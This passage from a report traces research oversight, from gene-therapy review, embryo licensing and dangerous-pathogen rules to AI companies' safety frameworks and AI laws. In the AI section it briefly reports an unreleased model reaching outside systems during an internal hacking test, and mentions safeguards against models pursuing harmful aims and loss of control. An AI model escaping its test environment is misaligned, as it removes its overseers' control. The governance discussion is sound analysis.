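The Milan experiments had shown that human cells with the added gene survived in mice while untreated cells did not. But the experiments used a different vector, and cells from a patient too healthy for the proposed trial. The group still judged the evidence promising enough. One RAC member asked how anyone could measure the effect in children already taking a replacement enzyme. A consultant answered that these patients still lacked effective immunity, so new responses to particular germs would be evidence that the genes were working.

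The RAC approved the trial on July 31. The FDA also had to agree, although experts considered the RAC's vote the most crucial, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Gene therapy wins OK to treat human disease*. Doctors treated the first patient, a four-year-old girl, on September 14. The review was detailed and changed the trial, but it was not fully independent of the researchers. W. French Anderson of NIH had helped write "Points to Consider" as a member of the working group, and by 1989 he was submitting his own data for review under it.

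### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver cannot properly dispose of ammonia. On September 13, 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected a modified cold virus (an adenovirus) carrying a working copy of the gene into the artery supplying his liver. The early trial was meant to test safety in adults with a partial deficiency. His immune system reacted much more strongly than other patients' had, his organs failed, and he died four days later. Steinbrook describes this as the first death directly attributed to gene transfer.

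At a RAC meeting that December, FDA officials said that Gelsinger had been ineligible because his liver was not working well enough (Stolberg 1999, *F.D.A. Officials Fault Penn Team in Gene Therapy Death*). His ammonia level was within the trial's limits when he enrolled, three months before the treatment, but it was high just before he was treated. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, later told *Scientific American* that the protocol had not made clear when the level had to be acceptable. According to *Distillations*, the researchers also had not told Gelsinger about side effects in earlier patients or about two monkeys that had died after high doses of adenovirus. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that the monkeys had a similar pattern of liver damage.

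Wilson also held shares in Genovo, a company that stood to gain if the trial succeeded. The *Wall Street Journal* later valued them at $13.5 million, though Wilson says he made much less. He denied that money had affected the study, and nobody has shown that it did. But a doctor with such a stake was poorly placed to decide whether a doubtful patient should go ahead, and the university had approved the arrangement.

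In January 2000 the FDA halted this trial and seven other investigational applications at the institute, citing "numerous serious deficiencies" in oversight and monitoring. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that the institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had caused the death. The university settled with Gelsinger's family without accepting responsibility and eventually closed the programme.

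The RAC had discussed this trial in December 1995, nearly four years before Gelsinger died. Its members could question the plan but could not check a patient's blood on the morning of treatment. They depended on researchers to report problems, and researchers often did not. After the death, NIH asked teams using adenoviruses to review their records. The teams disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported to NIH at the time. The FDA had also been solely responsible for regulatory review of gene therapy trials since 1996, and researchers could submit their protocols to it confidentially.

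NIH proposed that researchers report deaths and other serious adverse events within 15 days, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death*. The RAC was still discussing changes to the reporting rules a year later. The scandal therefore strengthened the monitoring of trials, which had been weak in a system built around reviewing them in advance.

Soon afterwards, five patients in gene therapy trials for immune deficiencies developed leukaemia, and one died. In at least some of these patients, the therapy had inserted the new gene beside a gene that can cause cancer. The RAC had insisted on a stronger warning about cancer in 1990, so its members had known of the danger a decade earlier, but no one could then say how likely it was.

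### Why the RAC stopped reviewing trials

Harold Varmus, NIH's director, proposed abolishing the RAC in 1996 because the FDA was already reviewing the same trials. After opposition, NIH instead cut the committee from 25 members to 15, and the RAC continued to discuss novel protocols in public. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, concluded that most trials no longer needed this extra review, because researchers understood the risks better, other regulators could handle ordinary cases, and gene therapy was not necessarily the new technology that most deserved attention. The Scientist's *Ease Gene Therapy Reviews* notes that many researchers also considered RAC review a burden.

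From 2016, local IRBs and biosafety committees decided whether a protocol was unusual enough to send to the RAC, and in April 2019 NIH stopped reviewing protocols altogether. NIH relaxed its oversight as experience accumulated, as it had with the laboratory rules. NIH's reviews did duplicate the FDA's, but the FDA's are confidential, and Walters and colleagues point out that no federal body now examines individual protocols in public. They want a presidential bioethics commission to publicly examine any proposal to edit genes that children would inherit.

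### Britain's embryo authority

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Because IVF fertilises eggs outside the body, scientists could also study the embryos. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public, but never published this evidence or explained how it had used it. In its July 1984 report, the committee recommended a statutory licensing authority and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory.

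The limit is based on a biological change at about 15 days, when a band of cells called the primitive streak forms and the embryo begins to separate into the layers that become different parts of the body. After this it can no longer split into twins, so some people argue that a distinct individual exists only from then on. An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* adds that scientists at the time had trouble keeping embryos alive in the laboratory at all, and two weeks seemed more than enough for research. The rule therefore barely restricted their work, which probably made it easier to accept.

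Parliament was much more hostile to embryo research than the committee. In debates that October and November, most speakers in both houses opposed it, and one lord called it "murder in a moral sense". *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* reports that the debates alarmed scientists. Within weeks, officials at the Medical Research Council, the government's main funder of medical research, were considering a voluntary licensing scheme with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. This led to the Voluntary Licensing Authority of 1985.

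Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here?* dates its first meeting to three days before the next threat, a bill from Enoch Powell, a Unionist politician and former Conservative. The bill would have banned all embryo research and made it a crime to possess an embryo except to transfer it to a patient. Doctors would have needed the health secretary's permission to fertilise an egg. The bill passed its second reading in February 1985 but did not become law.

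Ministers later offered Parliament a choice between licensing research and banning it. Earlier votes suggested that four in five members of the Commons wanted to give embryos the full rights of a human being, according to The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*. The voluntary system gave scientists time to make their case, which included the prospect of testing embryos for serious genetic diseases before pregnancy. Parliament chose licensing in 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created an authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, whoever paid for them, and made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* gives ten years in prison as the maximum penalty for violating the act.

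Public unease about IVF led to the Warnock committee, and researchers' fear of a ban led to the voluntary authority. No exposure of injured patients or broken rules seems to have prompted either one. Britain's embryo authority is therefore proactive in the basic sense, and it came before any known harm to patients from the research. It is not proactive in the strictest sense if experiments on hospital patients, which Maurice Pappworth exposed in the 1960s, count as a related field. People who believe that destroying an embryo is killing would also deny that the authority was proactive, because in their view the wrong had already begun and the authority licensed it.

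The 14-day rule began to constrain research in practice only in 2016, when scientists showed that they could grow embryos for longer. Published experiments have stopped at the limit, but *The beginning of becoming a human* counts at least one article a year since then that proposes moving it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics credits the act with lasting more than 35 years and has asked the government to update it.

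### The American board that lapsed

The United States had started earlier. Federal regulations allowed the government to fund IVF research only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board, which began work in the late 1970s. In 1979 the board cautiously supported embryo research, with the 14-day limit, but the health secretary never accepted its recommendations. In 1980 the government diverted the board's budget to the President's Commission, which later wrote *Splicing Life*, and the board shut down.

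The regulation stayed in force, and because no board existed to review proposals, its review requirement became a ban on government funding of the research. Private clinics continued the work using patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1988 that, by not funding the research, the government had lost its most direct way of influencing the field.

Congress lifted the restriction in 1993, and the next year an NIH panel supported funding some embryo research. President Bill Clinton rejected the panel's advice to sometimes pay for creating embryos for research. Congress then used the annual budget to prohibit federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. No abuse by IVF researchers had been exposed before the board lapsed or before the ban passed. Cook-Deegan attributes the deadlock largely to the politics of abortion, which had also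 nearly defeated embryo research in Britain.

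## Dangerous pathogens: accidents, attacks and early warnings, 1973–2026

Britain's embryo authority and the American rules on recombinant DNA were established before any harm had been exposed in their fields. But governments mostly tightened the rules on dangerous natural germs only after laboratory escapes, a fraudulent purchase and an attack by mail. Scientists and government advisers worried about experiments that might make germs more dangerous before any were known to have hurt anyone. The US government was slow to turn that worry into rules, though, and usually acted after something had frightened the public.

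| What came just before | Rule or body |
|---|---|
| 1973: smallpox escapes from a London laboratory | 1975: Britain sets up the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group |
| 1978: smallpox kills a photographer in Birmingham | 1981: Britain makes laboratories notify the safety regulator and replaces the advisory group |
| 1995: an Ohio man buys plague bacteria by mail | 1996: Congress orders controls on transfers of dangerous germs |
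| 2001: anthrax letters | 2002: Congress extends the controls to possession |
| 2001: mousepox paper; 2003: expert report | 2004: the US announces a biosecurity advisory board |
| 2011: bird flu transmission experiments | 2012: first US policy on research that others could misuse |
| 2014: accidents at federal laboratories | 2014: funding pause, followed by a review policy in 2017 |
| From 2020: dispute over the origin of COVID-19 | 2024: broader review policy; 2025: executive order; 2026: funding ban |

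### Two smallpox escapes in Britain

In March 1973 an assistant at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox after watching a colleague handle the virus on an open bench. Doctors did not recognise the disease at first and put her on a general ward. She survived, but two people visiting the patient in the next bed caught it and died. George Godber, who as chief medical officer had helped spread research ethics committees through British hospitals, then led a working party on dangerous germs. The working party recommended a national body, and the government set up the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group in 1975. The group inspected laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs and advised whether they should continue.

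One of them was a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, run by the virologist Henry Bedson. The group let the work continue despite the laboratory's poor facilities. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above, fell ill with smallpox. She died a month later and is the last person known to have died of the disease. An official inquiry found that some of the laboratory's staff had no special training, and that Bedson had misled the World Health Organization (WHO) about how much smallpox work he was doing. The investigators thought the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court cleared the university of breaking safety law, and nobody has established the route.

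The advisory group was therefore set up in response to the first escape and before the second. Like the committee that reviewed Jesse Gelsinger's gene therapy trial, it depended on researchers to report what happened after its reviews.

### Plague by mail and the anthrax letters

American laboratories had plenty of guidance on dangerous germs by the 1970s but few binding rules. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, two federal agencies issued rules on shipping infectious material in 1974, and by 1979 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH had a system of four biosafety levels matched to the danger of the germ. NIH required local biosafety committees only for recombinant DNA, though most came to review work with deadly natural germs voluntarily.

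In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a nonprofit collection that supplies cultures to researchers. The collection sent them, and its staff became suspicious only when he telephoned to ask why the order was taking so long. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting himself on the order. Congress closed part of this gap with an antiterrorism law in April 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing. Laboratories now had to register with the CDC before sending or receiving germs and toxins on a list of "select agents", but a laboratory that already had them and never transferred any did not have to register.

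In the fall of 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In June 2002 Congress extended registration to everyone who possessed or used select agents, and required the government to vet people with access to them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008 before any trial. A National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had legitimate access, and controls on transfers could not have stopped him. Vetting might have stopped him, though he had already worked there for decades.

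Each law responded fairly closely to the event before it, but neither created a committee to judge whether an experiment was worth its risk. The select agent rules govern who may hold a germ and how securely. They apply regardless of who funds the work, so they cover private laboratories that NIH's biosafety rules do not.

### The biosecurity advisory board

In early 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox much deadlier. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and other scientists feared that somebody could apply the result to a human disease. Legitimate work like this, whose results others could use to do harm, is called dual-use research.

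The National Academies asked a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink to study the problem. The committee's 2003 report used the mousepox paper as a main example and listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. It suggested building on NIH's existing system for recombinant DNA, with local biosafety committees as the first step, and also recommended a national board. The government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, and it first met in 2005.

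Whether the NSABB was proactive depends on how one classifies the anthrax letters. The board came before any scandal over dual-use research itself, since no attack had been traced to published research and the mousepox experiment had harmed no people and broken no rule. But the letters had killed five people, and by 2002 investigators suspected that the anthrax came from an American laboratory. If germ research is treated as a single field, the board came late. The experts concentrated on publications and experiments rather than on locks and background checks because of the mousepox paper, which appeared months before the letters, but the government probably listened to them because of the letters.

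Although the board was set up early, it had little effect at first because it could only advise. In 2007 it proposed local review of dual-use research, but the government did not issue a policy requiring it until 2014.

### Bird flu, the accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. No rule had required anyone to examine the risk of misuse before the experiments began. The NSABB saw the papers shortly before publication, and in December it advised the journals to leave out important details. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work, and the pause lasted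 a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, though it was divided over the Rotterdam paper.

The government issued its first dual-use policy that same week. It told federal agencies to look for experiments with 15 listed germs and toxins that might have any of seven worrying effects, such as making a vaccine useless. A second policy in 2014 gave universities a formal part in the review. The bird flu experiments caused a controversy rather than a scandal, and the first policy came before any known harm from this kind of work. However, the government issued it only after public alarm, even though most of its content had been available since 2007.

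Three safety lapses came to light in the summer of 2014. Dozens of CDC workers might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. A scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. The CDC also disclosed that it had sent another government laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill. In October the White House cited these lapses when it paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger traits. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible.

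In the three accidents, laboratories failed to kill bacteria, keep track of old samples and prevent contamination. None of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. But critics of the bird flu work had been asking for a pause for nearly three years, and the accidents seem to have given officials a reason to grant it. The Brooklyn cancer-cell case had similarly given urgency to a policy that NIH already had in mind.

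NIH had to decide which projects the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes how, in 2016, an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists discussed whether a proposal for coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, but let it through without looking much further. The group's reading of the emails is unfriendly. But whatever one thinks of this case, there is an obvious problem with asking a funder's own staff to decide whether the funder's projects are too dangerous.

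In 2017 the White House replaced the pause with guidance for reviewing projects before funding them, and the health department set up a panel to examine those likely to create, transfer or use enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the department's reviews generally assess the risks and planned safeguards, but that the department tells the public too little about the reviews. In 2023 GAO had recommended that the department publish who carries out the reviews and how they apply the criteria. As of December 2025 the department had not done so, and the government had not acted on a recommendation that a single body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones.

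The auditors also found broad agreement that the research carries risks and has taught scientists how germs infect people, but none on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. Reviewers therefore have to weigh a small chance of a very large harm against benefits that experts disagree about.

### The executive order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

The pandemic made oversight of this research much more political. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a single policy that NIH describes as merging the earlier dual-use and pandemic-pathogen policies. It never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had prepared for it to start on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Donald Trump ordered that it be revised or replaced within 120 days.

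The administration named the trigger for the order. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), refers to laboratory accidents "such as those that likely caused COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu". Many scientists think the evidence on COVID-19 points to infected animals instead. The order still counts as a reaction to a scandal, because a suspected accident can prompt reform even if it never happened.

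Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and in June it moved to suspend or end existing projects. It paused 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so the tuberculosis projects were not what most people had in mind as dangerous research.

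The replacement policy was more than ten months late. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes. It drops the old lists of germs and covers any biological agent. Federal agencies may not fund work that aims at one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of reaching one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Work that only might reach such an outcome can go ahead after review:

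1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could qualify, and an official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law.
2. If it could, the scientist and a local review committee analyse the risks and benefits. They write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the banned category if an agency is considering funding it.
3. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
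4. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the local committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work does not qualify. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The national body is a considerable change from the 2017 system, in which each department reviewed the projects it wanted to fund. It is also closer to the independent board the Tuskegee panel asked for in 1973, though it covers only one kind of research and federal officials will sit on it.

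The main objection is that the line between banned and reviewable work depends on how likely a bad outcome is, which researchers often cannot know in advance. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general, as 虎嗅网 reports. The policy has two other gaps. It requires the local committee to have five members with scientific expertise but only encourages including outsiders from the community, whereas a biosafety committee must have two. It also only urges institutions with no federal money to comply, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

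It is not yet clear how the policy works in practice. The agencies had until mid-October to set up the national body and until mid-November to publish guidance, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until both exist, so some researchers have probably been waiting for a decision since the summer of 2025.

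Controls on the sale of synthetic DNA have moved faster. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) calls American practice "a progression of reactive steps". It began when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and companies developed software to screen orders a few years later. The companies were reacting to a demonstration, but they acted before anyone was known to have used ordered DNA in an attack. On November 5, 2026, the White House announced that recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy from suppliers that meet federal standards. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that a government agency will now verify the screening, whereas the government used to rely mainly on suppliers' own assurances.

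### How well local biosafety committees work

The local biosafety committees date from the recombinant DNA rules of 1976. Nobody has measured how many infections or escapes they have prevented, and the evidence on whether they do their job at all is mixed.

The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, exposed the best-known failure. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory, and the university did not report it to the CDC as the select agent rules required. The group found out by requesting the university's records. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research in 2007, and the university paid a $1 million fine. In 2004 the group had asked hundreds of biosafety committees for their minutes, and many could not show that they met regularly.

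*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a 2024 survey of American institutions, found large differences in how they handle dual-use research. Public and nonprofit institutions were more likely than companies to review experiments the policy did not cover, and respondents with larger biosafety teams described better systems for reporting violations. Respondents were describing their own workplaces, so the results may make well-staffed institutions look better than they are. But it is plausible that a committee supported by one overworked safety officer misses more problems.

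Many committees are also no longer local in the original sense. As gene therapy trials spread to small clinics without committees, the clinics hired commercial services to provide them. The share of registered committees run from outside rose from 35 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2021, according to *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research*. Outside committees avoid a long-standing complaint about review boards for human research, that members have to turn down their own colleagues. But they depend on clients who can switch to another service, and they may know less about the building where the research takes place.

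NIH has started to make the committees more transparent. Institutions must post the minutes of meetings held since June 1, 2025, and NIH now publishes members' names, as University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) explains. A draft policy of August 2026, set out in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would widen the committees' remit to biohazards in general. Each institution would have to file an assurance, as those doing human and animal research have done for decades, and could not do covered research until NIH approved the assurance. A committee's approval would last at most three years. The rules would cover privately funded work at any institution with NIH funding, and a new national centre would collect data on accidents and near misses, which might finally show whether the committees make a difference.

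No final version seems to have come out by early December 2026. It would take effect six months after publication, so the committees are still working under the old guidelines, though they must now also publish minutes. NIH presents the overhaul as a way to keep up with changing science and does not name an accident as the cause, but the argument over COVID-19 probably played a part.

### Mirror life

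Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, building its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might be unable to attack it. Food could be scarce for it, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that the lack of predators might let it spread anyway.

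In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a long technical report, and called for nobody to create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had earlier worked towards mirror life. The group does not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. No laboratory has made them, and most experts think it is one to three decades away, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

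The warning led to much discussion and some voluntary restraint. A fund set up to study the risks commissioned a workshop from the National Academies, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester during 2025. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and two American funders said they would not pay for work to create mirror organisms (Ecoticias). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, since regulating the technologies that lead to mirror life would need more discussion. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built some of the parts, including enzymes (quoted in BBC Science Focus).

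The first binding measure on mirror life is in a footnote to the American policy of July 2026, which counts the creation of mirror organisms among the dangerous experiments that federal agencies may not fund. This is a condition on grants, not a law, and 虎嗅网 reported in September that no government had formally legislated against mirror life. No body seems to have been set up specifically to oversee it. In the United States, oversight will fall to the general review system, which does not exist yet.

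The mirror-life funding ban came before any scandal or harm, and before anyone had made a mirror organism. It was therefore more clearly ahead of the danger than the recombinant DNA rules, which NIH wrote after scientists had begun the experiments. On the strictest reading, though, the ban doesn't count as coming before a scandal, because it was part of a policy that resulted from the dispute over COVID-19. Without that dispute, the scientists' warning might have produced only codes and meetings for some years. The ban came 19 months after that warning, whereas in 1974 NIH set up the RAC within three months of the biologists' letter.

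The promise has also been easy to keep so far. Like the 14-day limit on embryo research in the 1980s, it forbids something that nobody can yet do, and nearly everyone agrees that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous. People disagree about the research that leads up to one. Mirror versions of proteins tend to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, which could make them good drugs, but some of the same tools would help someone build a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists a commentary and a news article that *Nature* published in September 2025 on whether to restrict research on mirror molecules. A limit on that research would affect work that scientists are already doing, and neither the American policy nor the voluntary pledges clearly set one.

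## Review inside AI companies up to mid-2026

American rules on experiments on people and on dangerous germs mostly apply as conditions of federal grants. Technology companies usually pay for their own research, so for years they could decide whether to have it reviewed. Facebook and Google set up early committees after public or internal protests. The safety frameworks that AI companies adopted from 2023 concern disasters that had not yet happened, so they are the best evidence that the industry acted early. But they mostly govern the release of models, and each company's executives make the final decisions.

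### Facebook's panel and Google's council

According to Fox News, Facebook let researchers change what a small fraction of its users saw in their news feeds for a week in January 2012, to test whether moods spread through what people read. Many people were angry when the study appeared in 2014, because the company had tried to influence users' emotions without telling them. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), the company's chief technology officer, wrote that it had been "unprepared for the reaction". He accepted that more senior people should have reviewed the study and that the company should have considered other methods.

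A scandal clearly prompted Facebook to create an internal panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Researchers had to go through extra review before starting work on particular groups of people or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. The review was private. According to a 2014 commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, nobody could judge the panel without knowing much more about its members and process.

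Two Facebook employees later published an account of the company's review system. Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* describes a standing committee of five employees, including experts in law, ethics, communications and policy. The inclusion of a communications expert suggests that the committee was partly meant to protect the company's reputation, though someone who thinks about how outsiders will react may also notice ethical problems. Secrecy remained common at other companies, and Kherroubi Garcia (2023), in *Looking before we leap*, a summary of a report on research ethics committees, still listed a lack of transparency among the main problems with corporate committees.

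On March 26, 2019, Google named eight people to an outside council that would advise it on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Time traces the council to 2018, when an employee rebellion forced Google to retreat from a military contract and the company adopted the principles. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions.

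Within a week, one member had declined the invitation. Hundreds of employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on gay and transgender people. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. The company had picked the members itself, apparently without finding out whether its staff would accept them.

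An outside board can also fail after it has begun work. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for about three years. Nine of the 11 members resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third of the leading companies to adopt one, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

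OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the version in force in mid-2026. It works in six steps:

1. The company chooses which capabilities to track. Each must have a plausible path to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must be measurable, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.
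2. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches High for biological weapons if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment.
3. Staff run automated tests on each new model the framework covers. If the results are unclear, they can add "deep dives", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. They test a version that hardly ever refuses a request, because they want to see everything it can do.
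4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough, and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

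OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that the company had not worked out what the Critical safeguards should be. OpenAI's policy was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked them out.

The advisory group has little formal power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. The board's committee matters more, because a board of directors has legal power over the chief executive. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned and publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. The board formed the committee less than two weeks later, in May 2024. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the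 committee was partly a response to criticism.

Anthropic began with a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version in force from July 8, 2026) argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The company still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

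The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any expensive precaution in a competitive industry. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not arisen yet.

The policy now relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must also approve any report whose case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already pose. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust has also been able to request an outside review since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of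 changes.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. The commentary on version 3.1 calls that version an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

### Releases, internal use and experiments

An IRB decides whether researchers may start testing a drug on people, while FDA approval determines whether doctors may prescribe it to the public. AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly like FDA approval, except that the company judges its own product.

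The companies had begun to extend this review to models that only their own staff used. Google DeepMind (2025), which had previously reviewed only external launches, announced that it would also review large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. OpenAI's framework covered internal AI agents if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. It also called for safeguards to be in place before large-scale internal use of any model with High hacking ability, in case the model acted on harmful aims of its own. Anthropic promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significantly greater risks than those it had already analysed. The analysis would be useful to outsiders, but staff might have been using the model for weeks before it was published.

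None of these published policies required researchers to submit individual experiments to a committee before starting them. The companies may have had unpublished procedures for this. Facebook's 2014 panel was closer to an IRB in this respect, though it dealt with much smaller dangers.

The gap matters because a test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. Researchers testing how well a model can hack remove most of its tendency to refuse and give it good tools. Experiments that make a germ more transmissible in order to study the danger raise a similar problem. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test, and by August the company was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

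### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act turned parts of the voluntary system into law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises both for company staff. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased models from theft. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

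California's SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to publish it or failing to report an incident. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on risk and report a serious danger. A binding framework resembles the written assurances that American universities give the government about their research on people and animals. Its weakness is that a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

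The EU's rules start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance in other ways. Under the code, companies must assess the risks of weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They normally need independent outside evaluators for a new model, and the code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access.

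The deadlines for reporting incidents differ:

| Event | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
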